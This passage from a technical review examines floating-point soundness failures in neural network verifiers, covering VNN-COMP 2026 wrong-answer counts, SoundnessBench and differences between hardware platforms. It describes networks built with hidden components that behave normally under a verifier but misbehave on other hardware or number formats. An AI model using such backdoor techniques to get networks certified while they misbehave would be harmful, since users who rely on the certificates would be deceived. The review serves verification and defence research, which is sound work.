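Such failures should be very rare on ordinary networks and images. If worst-case margins were spread evenly between 0 and 10, only one image in ten million would fall within 10⁻⁶ of zero. Real margins are not evenly spread, but a test set of 10,000 images is still unlikely to contain such an image. The size of the margin also determines whether rounding matters outside verification. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes numerical differences between systems as harmless when the margin is large, and observable only when they change the leading answer.

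Real images are also much coarser than the ones in the attack. Jia and Rinard tuned the brightness to within 10⁻⁷ and changed pixels by 2 × 10⁻⁷, whereas an ordinary 8-bit image has only 256 levels per pixel, about 0.004 apart. When Murray restricted both images to these levels and used the three ordinary networks at their usual radii, the search found no failures. The search could have missed some, and its result doesn't apply to inputs that don't come in fixed steps, such as the distances and angles in ACAS Xu.

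Jin and colleagues argue that their attack is stronger because it works on unaltered test images. They move an image towards another label in small steps until the label changes, then use the verifier to check whether the original image is robust at exactly that distance. On an ordinary MNIST network, a Gurobi-based verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%) as robust. On a very small network, β-CROWN certified 53 of 2,078. These rates are much higher than one would expect by chance, because Jin and colleagues chose the radius instead of the image. They also measured the distance in floating point, so some of the adversarial images may lie slightly outside the radius.

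An attacker gains little from a borderline failure in a network that wasn't designed to fool the verifier. An image that is barely robust at ε = 0.1 usually has a genuine adversarial example at 0.1001, and 0.1 does not mark the point where perturbations become dangerous. As with solver tolerances, the failures matter more in a search for the exact distance at which a label changes. They matter most when the network's developer has a reason to cheat. In Murray's biased networks and Jia and Rinard's rescaled one, an error in the seventh digit produces a wrong label, and a verifier that models only real arithmetic cannot distinguish these networks from ordinary ones.

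In 2022, Jin and colleagues knew of no certified-robustness system in use, so the harm was still hypothetical. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which builds on MIPVerify's encoding, still describes MIPVerify as "sound and complete", which is true only in real arithmetic. Jia and Rinard recommend stating explicitly which implementations a verifier's results cover, even if the verifier accounts for rounding, because switching to Winograd convolution or a less precise number format can invalidate a proof.

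## Wrong answers found by verifier competitions and test suites

Most of the failures so far needed an unusual network or a carefully chosen input. Verifiers' error rate on ordinary queries is harder to measure because nobody knows the right answers to many of those queries. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, which runs many verifiers on the same queries and compares their answers. In 2026, thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 queries. The organisers, Ladner and colleagues, counted 1,135 wrong answers, 955 of them from a single unfinished tool, but did not trace any to rounding.

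### How the competition judges an answer

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 15/16, or about 94%. The penalty was the same in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. As another safeguard, teams choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Teams can still tune a tool to a benchmark (a family of related queries), since many benchmarks return every year.

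The organisers rerun counterexamples in ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignore any output values the tool reported. If the rerun confirms the violation, every tool that answered UNSAT loses 150 points. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, the UNSAT answers count as correct.

Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers stopped because a tolerance enlarges the set of acceptable inputs, so the relaxed query can have a counterexample when the original has none. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample to the relaxed one.

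The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within its region. The output may miss its constraint by up to 10⁻⁴, but a counterexample that relies on this tolerance earns points for the tool that found it without penalizing tools that answered UNSAT. Suppose a violation requires y ≤ 0 and the rerun gives y = 0.00005. The tool that answered SAT and the tools that answered UNSAT all get 10 points, although one side must be wrong. If the rerun gives y = −10⁻⁹, the counterexample is fully valid and each tool that answered UNSAT loses 150 points.

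That second outcome can be unfair to a verifier that is right about the real-valued network. If the exact value of y is +10⁻⁹ and rounding in ONNX Runtime makes it negative, the property holds in real arithmetic and fails only in the program the competition uses to judge results. MIPVerify could lose points this way on Jia and Rinard's barely robust images, even where its proofs were mathematically correct. The organisers fixed the software versions so that others can at least reproduce their decisions.

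Harmless rounding can also break the strict rule for inputs. If a pixel may be at most 0.1, a tool that works in binary32 may return the nearest number it can represent, about 0.1000000015. This input lies outside the region when compared exactly with the written limit, even if the network's output is just as wrong at 0.0999.

### The error counts for 2026

The main track produced these totals. "Accepted" means that the organisers counted the answer as correct.

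| Verifier | Accepted answers | Wrong answers | Benchmarks with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 | |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT-ReLU |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
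| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT-ReLU |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | safeNLP (54), four on three others |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generation |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks |

The tools other than Agate gave 180 wrong answers and about 24,000 accepted ones, an error rate of roughly 0.7%. NeuralSAT and nnenum gave 140 of the wrong answers on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 queries about small networks that classify sentences.

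The count includes false proofs, counterexamples that fail when rerun, and SAT answers with no counterexample attached. Only false proofs would lead a user to trust an unsafe network.

Agate's errors have the clearest explanation. Its developer says a last-minute programming error in the code that prepares counterexamples made those counterexamples invalid. This fits the results, since the organisers accepted none of its SAT answers. Agate also couldn't handle strict inequalities, so it might have confused "less than" with "at most".

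On safeNLP, tools other than NeuralSAT settled every query, 418 as UNSAT and 662 as SAT. NeuralSAT got 390 of the UNSAT queries right, so at most 28 of its 86 errors can be on UNSAT queries. At least 58 are therefore on queries that have a real counterexample. On each of these, NeuralSAT either reported UNSAT or returned an input that wasn't a valid counterexample. The published totals don't show which, or whether rounding, a bug or the stricter rule for inputs was responsible.

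The penalty sharply lowers a verifier's score even when its error rate is modest. NeuralSAT answered 89% of the safeNLP queries correctly but scored zero on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved six more SoundnessBench queries than Vibecheck but finished behind it because of one wrong answer.

### False proofs that the competition can miss

A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers can check counterexamples directly, so the error counts reflect bad counterexamples more reliably than false proofs.

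SobolBox, a tool that mostly searches for violations, shows how lenient this test is. It samples inputs, looks for the largest and smallest outputs near the most promising samples, and returns UNSAT if the range it found contains no violation. The true range can be wider, so its developer describes these answers as unsound. The organisers accepted 204 of its UNSAT answers and marked only two of its answers, of either kind, as wrong. Although this method cannot prove anything, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs on the image-generation benchmark, more than any other tool.

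Most of those 204 answers are probably true, because when a careful search finds no violation, there often is none. But if a method that doesn't attempt a proof can do this well, a low error count can't establish that a verifier is sound. NNV had no wrong answers, yet one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

A more puzzling result comes from a benchmark of 200 robustness queries on vision transformers, a more complicated type of image network. ACT answered UNSAT on all 200, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123 and Vibecheck on 111. The benchmark's designers had removed queries that were easy to prove and those where an attack found an adversarial example. They warn that the remaining queries may not reveal unsound verifiers. No tool found a counterexample, so all 200 of ACT's answers counted as correct.

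ACT may have a method that works unusually well on these networks, but its results on the distribution-shift benchmark give some reason for doubt. Eight of that benchmark's 72 queries have counterexamples. ACT answered all 64 UNSAT queries correctly but only one of those eight, and the organisers marked its other seven answers as wrong. If those seven were false proofs, ACT may answer UNSAT too often, and its perfect result on the transformers would be much less convincing.

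ACT runs sample inputs through the network and compares each neuron's value with the bounds the verifier computed for it. A value outside its bounds exposes an error even when the final verdict is right. The size of the gap can help identify the cause. A gap of 10⁻⁷ suggests rounding, while a gap of 0.5 in a network with ordinary weights suggests a bug. The check can only find errors at the inputs it samples.

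### Benchmarks with known answers

Testing for false proofs is easier if the designer of a query already knows the answer. SAT-ReLU uses random logic formulas, 50 known to be satisfiable and 50 known to be unsatisfiable, and turns each into a network with one hidden layer. Each input stands for a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For example, the condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" can become the neuron max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.

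The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no logical meaning. The network therefore has a second output, y₂, that is positive whenever some input is neither 0 nor 1. The query is whether any input values give y₁ ≥ 1, meaning that the formula is true, and y₂ ≤ 0.

This makes the benchmark unusually sensitive to small errors. The network is continuous, and y₂ is positive at inputs arbitrarily close to a valid one, so y₂ must be exactly 0 at the valid input. Every counterexample therefore lies on the boundary. If rounding raises a verifier's lower bound on y₂ from 0 to 10⁻⁹, the verifier wrongly rules the counterexample out. A verifier can also fail without any rounding if a programming error makes it treat a proof that y₂ ≥ 0 as ruling out y₂ ≤ 0.

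In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck and Bright answered all 100 queries correctly. CORA answered all 50 unsatisfiable formulas correctly and made one error on a satisfiable one, while SuperSimple made 14 errors in total. The organisers still scored these queries by comparing the tools' answers with each other, but Ladner and colleagues say future competitions may use the known answers instead.

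*SoundnessBench* uses image-style networks with planted counterexamples, which an attack might find too easily. Many verifiers run an attack before attempting a proof. If the attack succeeds, the verifier returns SAT and never runs the code that might have produced a false proof. Training must therefore make the network misclassify the planted input while correctly classifying the inputs that the attack tries, so that the attack misses the counterexample.

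Training uses the PGD attack, which Zombori and colleagues also ran against their altered digit classifier. Keeping counterexamples hidden from attacks is one of the difficulties. The designers compare training settings by how many of up to ten counterexamples stay hidden, averaged over five random seeds. They recommend retraining the networks whenever a verifier adopts a stronger attack, because a counterexample is useful for this test only while attacks miss it.

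*SoundnessBench* revealed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. A false proof alone can't establish that the cause is a programming error, as the word "bugs" suggests, because rounding could produce the same verdict. A developer could distinguish the two by repeating the same computation in higher precision and checking whether the proof disappears.

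The 2026 competition included 60 SoundnessBench queries:

| Verifier | UNSAT accepted | SAT accepted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

At most 15 of these queries can be UNSAT, because α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to the other 45. NeuralSAT got 14 UNSAT queries right, so at least seven of its eight errors are on queries with counterexamples. Each of these errors could be a false proof or a counterexample that failed the rerun.

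CORA and PyRAT reached no verdict on most of the planted counterexamples, which is not penalized and does not mislead users. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, which is impressive, but its team proposed the benchmark and knew how the counterexamples were hidden.

### Verifiers with their attacks switched off

Tsao and Talbot wanted to test the part of a verifier that constructs proofs, so they switched off the attacks. They chose nine SAT-ReLU queries of three sizes and gave each verifier five minutes per query. All the wrong answers occurred on the three small ones:

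| Verifier | Small 1 | Small 2 | Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, processor | **UNSAT** | unknown | **UNSAT** |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics card | **UNSAT** | unknown | unknown |
| NeuralSAT, both | SAT | UNSAT | SAT |
| PyRAT, processor | timeout | UNSAT | timeout |
| PyRAT, graphics card | **UNSAT** | UNSAT | **UNSAT** |
| Marabou, processor | SAT | timeout | SAT |
| JET, both | SAT | timeout | SAT |

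The answers in bold are false proofs, since the first and third queries have counterexamples. In total, two leading verifiers produced five false proofs on SAT-ReLU, a benchmark on which α,β-CROWN made no mistakes in the competition. Its competition settings for SAT-ReLU combined attacks with a MILP solver, whereas Tsao and Talbot used its default branch and bound. A perfect competition result may therefore not apply to the settings an ordinary user runs.

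Tsao and Talbot blame floating-point rounding, which is plausible because the counterexamples have no slack. Both of PyRAT's false proofs also occurred on a GPU, where it can't control rounding. On a CPU it rounds outward, but that version timed out on both queries, so its results can't test the explanation. α,β-CROWN's different answers to the third query on different hardware also suggest numerical sensitivity, although one run may have got further through the search than the other. This evidence doesn't rule out a mishandled tie or another bug.

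They also use an example to argue that Gurobi is unsound. Gurobi and IBEX, a solver that computes guaranteed intervals, solved six equations containing sines and cosines. Three of Gurobi's six values fell outside IBEX's closest intervals, but the largest gap was only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, roughly thirty million times smaller than Gurobi's default tolerance. Gurobi doesn't guarantee exact solutions, so the example confirms only that its solutions are approximate and provides little evidence about wrong verdicts on neural networks.

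Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, encloses every value in an outward-rounded interval and runs on CPUs and GPUs. It narrows the intervals by working forwards and backwards through the network, and splits the input region when that isn't enough. JET gave no wrong answers, but it settled only two of the nine queries, both SAT, so the experiment produced no UNSAT proofs from JET to check.

NeuralSAT did best in this small test, with eight correct answers and one crash. Tsao and Talbot cite the crash's error message, "Unknown MIP solver error", as evidence of numerical instability, but an unknown solver error could have many causes.

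### What agreement among verifiers is worth

A user who can't check an UNSAT answer might run a second verifier. If each verifier gives a false proof on 1% of the queries that have counterexamples, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one such query in 10,000. But if a shared component causes all the errors, both will be wrong on one in 100, the same rate as a single verifier.

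Some verifiers share software. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright all listed Gurobi as a requirement, at least for some tasks. SuperSimple computes its bounds with a library written by α,β-CROWN's developers. Two tools that use the same solver can still give it different constraints, so a solver error may not affect both. But their agreement is weaker evidence that a result is correct than agreement between two independent tools would be.

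Separately written code gives better protection against bugs. Vibecheck's developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write the verifier over two months, and it came second with no recorded errors. However, it uses many of the same methods as older verifiers and would share any mistake in those methods.

Verifiers can also give wrong answers because they misinterpret the specification. Until 2026, the competition's specification format had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different input. A tool could then prove the wrong property without making any numerical mistake. The new format has a formal grammar and shared parsers. This reduces such discrepancies, but a bug in a shared parser could cause errors in several tools at once.

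How well agreement between tools rules out rounding errors depends on the margin. If the smallest margin is 0.1, ordinary rounding errors of about 10⁻⁶ shouldn't change any tool's verdict, and a disagreement probably comes from a bug. If the smallest margin is 10⁻⁷, several tools that compute in binary32 can agree and all be wrong. Even different solvers can fail on the same network, as Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK did on the one built by Zombori and colleagues.

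The most useful check on a verifier's answer comes from a tool with a different method and more careful arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for its CPU version. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so its agreement with the other tools may have been stronger evidence in 2025. Three tools, including PyRAT, settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries in 2026 and found no counterexample to 139 of them. Checking which arithmetic PyRAT used for each of those answers would raise confidence in them more than adding another tool that relies on ordinary binary32 bounds.

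Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring tools to submit a proof with every UNSAT answer, which would reduce the need for such comparisons. The organisers could then reject a faulty proof even if no competitor had found a counterexample.

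## Deployed networks: when the verified model and the running program differ

A checked proof for every UNSAT answer would show that the verifier was right about the real-valued network, but not what the program on a user's machine does with the same inputs. In Zombori and colleagues' network, the deployed program gave the mathematically correct labels, so the verifier was wrong about both the real-valued network and the deployed one. Szász and colleagues studied cases where the verifier is right about the real-valued network but the deployed network still behaves incorrectly. They claim that all the state-of-the-art verifiers they know of fail to guarantee the safety of deployed networks.

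### Theoretical and practical soundness

Their argument depends on the deployment environment, meaning all the hardware and software details that affect the numerical result. These include the number format, library, algorithm used for each layer and order of additions. If the environment fixes all of them, each input has only one possible output. But on parallel hardware the order of additions can change from run to run, so in general an environment gives each input a set of possible outputs.

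Suppose a verifier computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on a network's output over some region of inputs. The verifier is theoretically sound if the real-valued network's output always lies between L and U. This is already hard to achieve when the verifier computes L and U in floating point. The verifier is practically sound in a given environment if L and U enclose every output the network could produce there for any input in the region.

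Soundness for the real-valued network does not imply practical soundness, or vice versa. If the exact output is 1 but the deployed program always computes 0, the bounds [1, 1] are correct only for the real-valued network, and the bounds [0, 0] are correct only for the deployed program. The wider bounds [0, 1] are correct for both. Practical soundness also depends on the environment, so a verifier can be practically sound on one machine but not on another.

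### How the order of a sum changes the bounds

The sum 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 is enough to separate the two properties. Its exact value, 2⁵³ + 2, is a binary64 number, so nothing forces a computer to get it wrong. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of slides, lists what happens in each order:

| Order | binary64 result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
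| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

In the first two orders, the program adds each 1 separately to 2⁵³, and rounding discards both 1s. In the third, it adds the 1s together first, and every step is exact.

The last column shows interval arithmetic with outward rounding. In the first order, 2⁵³ + 1 lies between the binary64 numbers 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, so the interval becomes [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2]. Adding the second 1 gives exact endpoints of 2⁵³ + 1 and 2⁵³ + 3, which round outward to 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 4. This interval contains the results of all three orders.

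In the third order nothing needs rounding, so the interval shrinks to the single point 2⁵³ + 2, which is the exact real-valued sum. But if the deployed program adds from left to right, it computes 2⁵³, which lies outside the verifier's bounds. The verifier has made no arithmetic mistake, and one that used only exact fractions would return the same point.

A difference of 2 is tiny relative to a number of this size, but the next layer can subtract 2⁵³ and leave either 0 or 2, which can change how the rest of the network behaves.

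### When interval bounds and symbolic bounds hold

Verifiers currently use interval arithmetic and its variants to achieve provable theoretical soundness, but Szász and colleagues prove that, for these methods, theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Whether interval bounds contain the deployed program's outputs depends on how closely the verifier follows the program's steps.

Outward-rounded intervals are practically sound if the verifier performs the same operations as the deployed program, in the same order and format. If the program adds two numbers from the intervals [a, b] and [c, d], their exact sum lies between a + c and b + d. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program's rounded sum can't be below a + c rounded down or above b + d rounded up. The same reasoning applies to multiplication and ReLU, and repeating it for each operation covers the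 whole network.

The verifier's floating-point format does not have to match the deployed program's exactly, but it must not be more precise. Extra precision tightens the bounds on the real-valued network, and the tighter bounds can exclude the program's actual output. For example, a binary32 program evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to 0. A verifier that also uses binary32 gets the interval [0, 2], which contains both 0 and the exact value, 1. A binary64 verifier can represent every step exactly, so it returns [1, 1], which excludes 0.

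The guarantee no longer holds when the order of addition differs, as the third row of the table shows. No simple rule, such as always adding from left to right, restores it. If the network's file lists the terms as 1, 1 and 2⁵³, adding from left to right gives the narrow interval, but a program that adds from right to left gets a result outside it.

Symbolic bounds, the kind that CROWN and DeepPoly use, have a further weakness. They can miss the deployed result even when the verifier knows the exact order. Suppose the input x lies between 1 and 2, two neurons p and q both copy it, and the next neuron computes, from left to right,

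2⁵⁴p + 1 − 2⁵⁴q.

The exact value is always 1. The deployed program computes 0 in binary64, because numbers between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁵⁵ are 4 apart and rounding discards the 1. Plain interval arithmetic treats p and q as unrelated, so its interval is enormous and contains both 0 and 1. A symbolic method replaces p and q with x, cancels the two large terms, and returns [1, 1].

Rounding outward doesn't help here, because the symbolic calculation has no rounding. It cancels large intermediate numbers, which makes its bounds tight, but the deployed program still computes those numbers, with rounding error. Jia and Rinard's attack on CROWN exploited a similar mismatch, in which the verifier merged layers that the deployed program kept separate. To be practically sound, a symbolic method would have to add an allowance for the rounding in each of the program's steps.

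### The cost of covering every order

Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation than theoretical soundness. The real-valued network has one output for each input, whatever the order of its sums, but an environment that doesn't fix the order can produce many for the same input, and the bounds have to cover them all.

The number of orders grows extremely fast. With n terms, a program can group the additions in

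1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3)

different ways, if swapping the two numbers in a single addition doesn't count as a difference. That makes 3 ways for three terms and about 34 million for ten. A typical hidden neuron in the ACAS Xu networks adds 50 weighted inputs and a bias, which allows about 3 × 10⁷⁸ ways. Many of them give the same rounded result, but a verifier can't find the extremes by trying them all. The choices in one layer also affect which numbers the next layer has to add.

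A verifier can avoid enumerating the orders by using a formula that bounds the rounding error for all of them at once. The formula must cover the worst order even if the program never uses it, so the bounds get wider and the verifier proves fewer true properties.

### Networks that react to their environment

Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden components that detect features of the environment the network runs in. One kind reacts to the number format and another to the order of summation. The network behaves normally in one environment and misbehaves in another, typically one that differs from the verifier's own. They tested several well-known verification methods on these networks, and all of them were vulnerable.

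This result is a set of counterexamples. A single false proof is enough to refute the claim that a verifier's proofs always hold for the deployed network. The experiments don't show how often verifiers fail on ordinary networks, because the networks tested were built only to make them fail.

Running an adversarial attack alongside the verifier worked as a safeguard against the earlier Szeged network because that network misbehaved on every machine. A network that reacts to its environment, however, can pass every such test on the certifier's machine. The attack therefore has to run on the hardware and software used in deployment, with the same settings, and even then it can only find violations that occur during the test.

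Rerunning counterexamples has the same limit. VNN-COMP reruns them in ONNX Runtime, so it would reject an input that violates the property only on some other system.

### How much outputs vary between machines

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) measured how much a network's outputs vary between platforms. They ran the same trained image classifiers on the same inputs on 75 platforms, 64 using CPUs and 11 using GPUs, all with the same version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. For a single model and input, the platforms produced up to 26 different output vectors.

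On CPUs, a given machine always repeated its own result, and the differences between machines came from how they divide up sums. Modern processors add several numbers with one instruction, and newer ones can add more. A 256-bit instruction can update eight binary32 running totals at once and a 512-bit instruction sixteen, so the two group the terms differently. The number of cores also affects the output. In one comparison of nine processor designs, the two-core machines gave five different outputs and the machines with 16 or more cores gave three. With more cores, each core gets less work, sometimes too little to use the widest instructions, so some designs that had given different outputs gave the same one. Renting a larger version of the same cloud machine can therefore change a network's output.

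GPUs were less predictable. For each layer, the software times each candidate convolution algorithm only once and picks the fastest, so other activity on the machine can change which one it picks. When Schlögl and colleagues ran one classifier on the same input 33 times on the same graphics card, with a fresh session each time, the card used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. In Szász and colleagues' terms, that input's set of possible outputs had at least four members on a single machine.

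*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) compares the same calculation on two Nvidia graphics cards. It sums the squares of the entries in a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01, which should give 1. The A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the newer H100 about 0.99999905. These results are 15 binary32 steps apart, even though the calculation adds only positive numbers, so no cancellation occurs.

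Differences between manufacturers can be larger. *Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared an Nvidia H200 with four other accelerators on 100,000 artificial models, generated by recombining parts of about 4,000 real ones. Two outputs counted as equal if they differed by no more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ plus 0.01%.

| Accelerator | Agreement with Nvidia |
|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 99.8% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 99.6% |
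| Huawei Ascend 910B | 95% |
| Mac M4 Pro | 86% |

The tolerance is larger than most ordinary binary32 rounding errors, so these disagreements are serious. Wen and colleagues trace them mainly to faulty implementations of individual operations, different handling of special values such as NaN, and different instruction scheduling. The models are random combinations run on random inputs, so the percentages don't predict how often a real network would disagree. But the disagreements do show that practical soundness is a limited remedy, because a verifier that allows for every order of addition still assumes that each addition is correctly rounded. Its proof doesn't cover a library that computes the wrong function.

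Language models, which are far larger than anything these verifiers can handle, vary in the same way. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues found that the number of inputs processed together, the number and type of graphics cards, and the precision can all materially change a model's answers, even when it always picks the most likely next word. The number of inputs processed together complicates any definition of the environment, because the output for one user's input can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* points out that the common techniques for making such models faster work by changing the order of execution, the precision or the implementation of individual operations.

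A changed output usually doesn't change the decision. Schlögl and colleagues report that the differences rarely change the label of a natural image. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three systems compute different scores for the same question and only one picks a different word. But a deliberate search can find inputs that do change the decision. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (2025), Möller, Pirch and colleagues examined the libraries that do the matrix arithmetic on Intel, Nvidia and Apple hardware, and found inputs on which the same network gives conflicting predictions depending on the library.

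### The objection that the networks are artificial

The evidence so far suggests that failures are rare in ordinary networks. Natural images rarely change labels between machines, and Murray's search of ordinary networks at the usual radii found no failures. On frequency, this supports the obvious objection to Szász and colleagues that nobody trains a network containing a sum like 2⁵³ + 1 + 1. Murray accepts that a real-arithmetic certifier is sound for these networks "in this practical sense", but adds that this is only because the rounding errors are tiny, which the certifier never checks.

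That qualification matters most when the number format changes. In binary32, the largest radius at which Murray made an ordinary network fail was about 70,000 times smaller than the smallest usual radius. When the same networks ran in binary16, Murray found failures at radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, the largest only about 16 times smaller than that usual radius. Developers often reduce the precision of a finished network to make it faster, so someone could verify a network in binary32 and then deploy it in binary16, losing most of the 70,000-fold margin. The binary16 failures still occurred at radii smaller than anyone would normally certify, and Murray found them by starting from points very close to where the network's label changes.

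The objection is much weaker if the developer wants to deceive the user, because one dangerous network is then enough. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues altered standard pretrained image classifiers so that the label of one chosen image depended on the graphics card. This worked in at least 94% of attempts on almost every pair of cards, and the altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The exception was a pair of devices that computed identical results on one of the networks, so there was no difference to exploit.

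Möller, Imgrund and colleagues did not test verifiers, however, so their results should not be counted as failures of verification. Hardware differences this small can change a label only if the two leading scores are almost tied, so the altered network is very fragile at the chosen image. A verifier that checked robustness there at any ordinary ε should find a real counterexample nearby, and a correct one would refuse to certify the image. The networks of Szász and colleagues are more dangerous for a certifier because the verifier's bounds appear to leave a wide margin. The hardware experiments are mainly evidence against the narrower claim that no realistic network could depend on its environment. The attack also became ineffective when it had to control more than about four images in the same network.

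The practical risk therefore depends mostly on who supplied the network and which number format it runs in.

### Fixing the environment or allowing for all of them

One response is to keep the deployed program's order of operations fixed and have the verifier follow it. This requires finding out the order, which the model's developer usually doesn't choose because the software picks its low-level routines according to the hardware (*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, 2026). *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural network computations performed by someone else, mentions a tool called FPRev that works out the order of addition from the behaviour of a given combination of software and hardware. The verifier could then compute interval bounds by following the program step by step, although symbolic bounds would still need an allowance for the program's rounding.

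The order of operations must then stay fixed. TensorFlow has a setting that makes it choose the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest, which removes the variation caused by timing. But different graphics cards support different algorithms, so Schlögl and colleagues warn that results can still differ between cards. Nvidia's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural network routines, likewise does not guarantee bit-identical results across hardware generations. A proof that assumes one order would therefore have to specify the card and the software version.

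Changing the precision is not a dependable fix. Schlögl and colleagues ran one classifier on 14 CPU configurations and got nine different outputs in single precision, four in double and three in half. Half precision gave the fewest because coarse rounding can hide small differences, but there was almost no apparent pattern in which machines agreed. Whole-number arithmetic is more promising because adding whole numbers is exact in any order, unless the total becomes too large for the format. Schlögl and colleagues note that converting a network to whole-number arithmetic reportedly removes all the deviations. However, a network described as "8-bit" may still perform some steps in floating point, and the results of those steps can still differ between machines.

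The other response is a verifier whose bounds hold for every order of addition. In slides from February 2026, Szász describes an algorithm that handles the non-associativity of floating-point addition, and two verifiers that use it, FPSoundIBP (IBP stands for interval bound propagation) and FPSoundSymbolic. He writes that this approach is "uniquely capable" of bounding the effects of the environment-triggered networks, and that a paper is in preparation.

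The slides give no measurements, so the claim is hard to assess. Containing the backdoors is the easier part, because a verifier with very wide bounds would also contain them. The new verifiers would be useful if they could still prove robustness for ordinary networks at ordinary values of ε in a reasonable time. A published comparison with a verifier that assumes real arithmetic, counting the images each certifies on a standard classifier, would show how many certifications are lost by covering every order.

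## Outward rounding and safe bounds from approximate solvers

A verifier can use fast floating-point arithmetic and still avoid false proofs if its numerical errors can only make lower bounds too low or upper bounds too high. These looser bounds may still prevent it from proving some true properties. Bound propagation keeps its bounds valid by rounding intervals outward. For linear programs, a short calculation turns a solver's approximate answer into a bound that certainly holds.

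### Carrying an interval through a neuron

Outward-rounded interval arithmetic has one rule for sums and one for products:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [↓(a + c), ↑(b + d)]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [↓min(ac, ad, bc, bd), ↑max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

Here ↓ rounds down to a representable number and ↑ rounds up. The product rule needs all four combinations because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. A weight w is a single number, so wa and wb are enough. IEEE 754 hardware can round in either direction. A program that can't set the rounding direction can round to nearest and then move to the next representable number in the direction it needs.

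Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits. A neuron computes max(0, 0.333x₁ − 0.667x₂), with x₁ between 1 and 1.01 and x₂ between 0.504 and 0.51.

| Step | Exact range | Rounded to nearest | Rounded outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333x₁ | 0.333 to 0.33633 | 0.333 to 0.336 | 0.333 to 0.337 |
| −0.667x₂ | −0.34017 to −0.336168 | −0.340 to −0.336 | −0.341 to −0.336 |
| Sum | −0.00717 to 0.000162 | −0.007 to 0 | −0.008 to 0.001 |
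| After the ReLU | 0 to 0.000162 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.001 |

With rounding to nearest, the verifier wrongly classifies this neuron as never active. If the next layer has a weight of 10,000, the lost 0.000162 becomes 1.62. Outward rounding keeps the active case, but its upper bound is about six times the true one.

Interval arithmetic also doesn't account for neurons depending on the same inputs, and on real networks this usually widens the bounds much more than rounding does. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured both plain intervals and symbolic bounds on six networks. For input intervals 0.02 wide, the output intervals averaged about 210 wide with plain intervals and 0.41 with the best symbolic method. On the network with the most neurons, the symbolic method took 0.092 seconds on a CPU, compared with 0.058 for plain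 intervals. A practical verifier therefore needs symbolic bounds, which are harder to protect from rounding errors.

### Rounding errors in the coefficients

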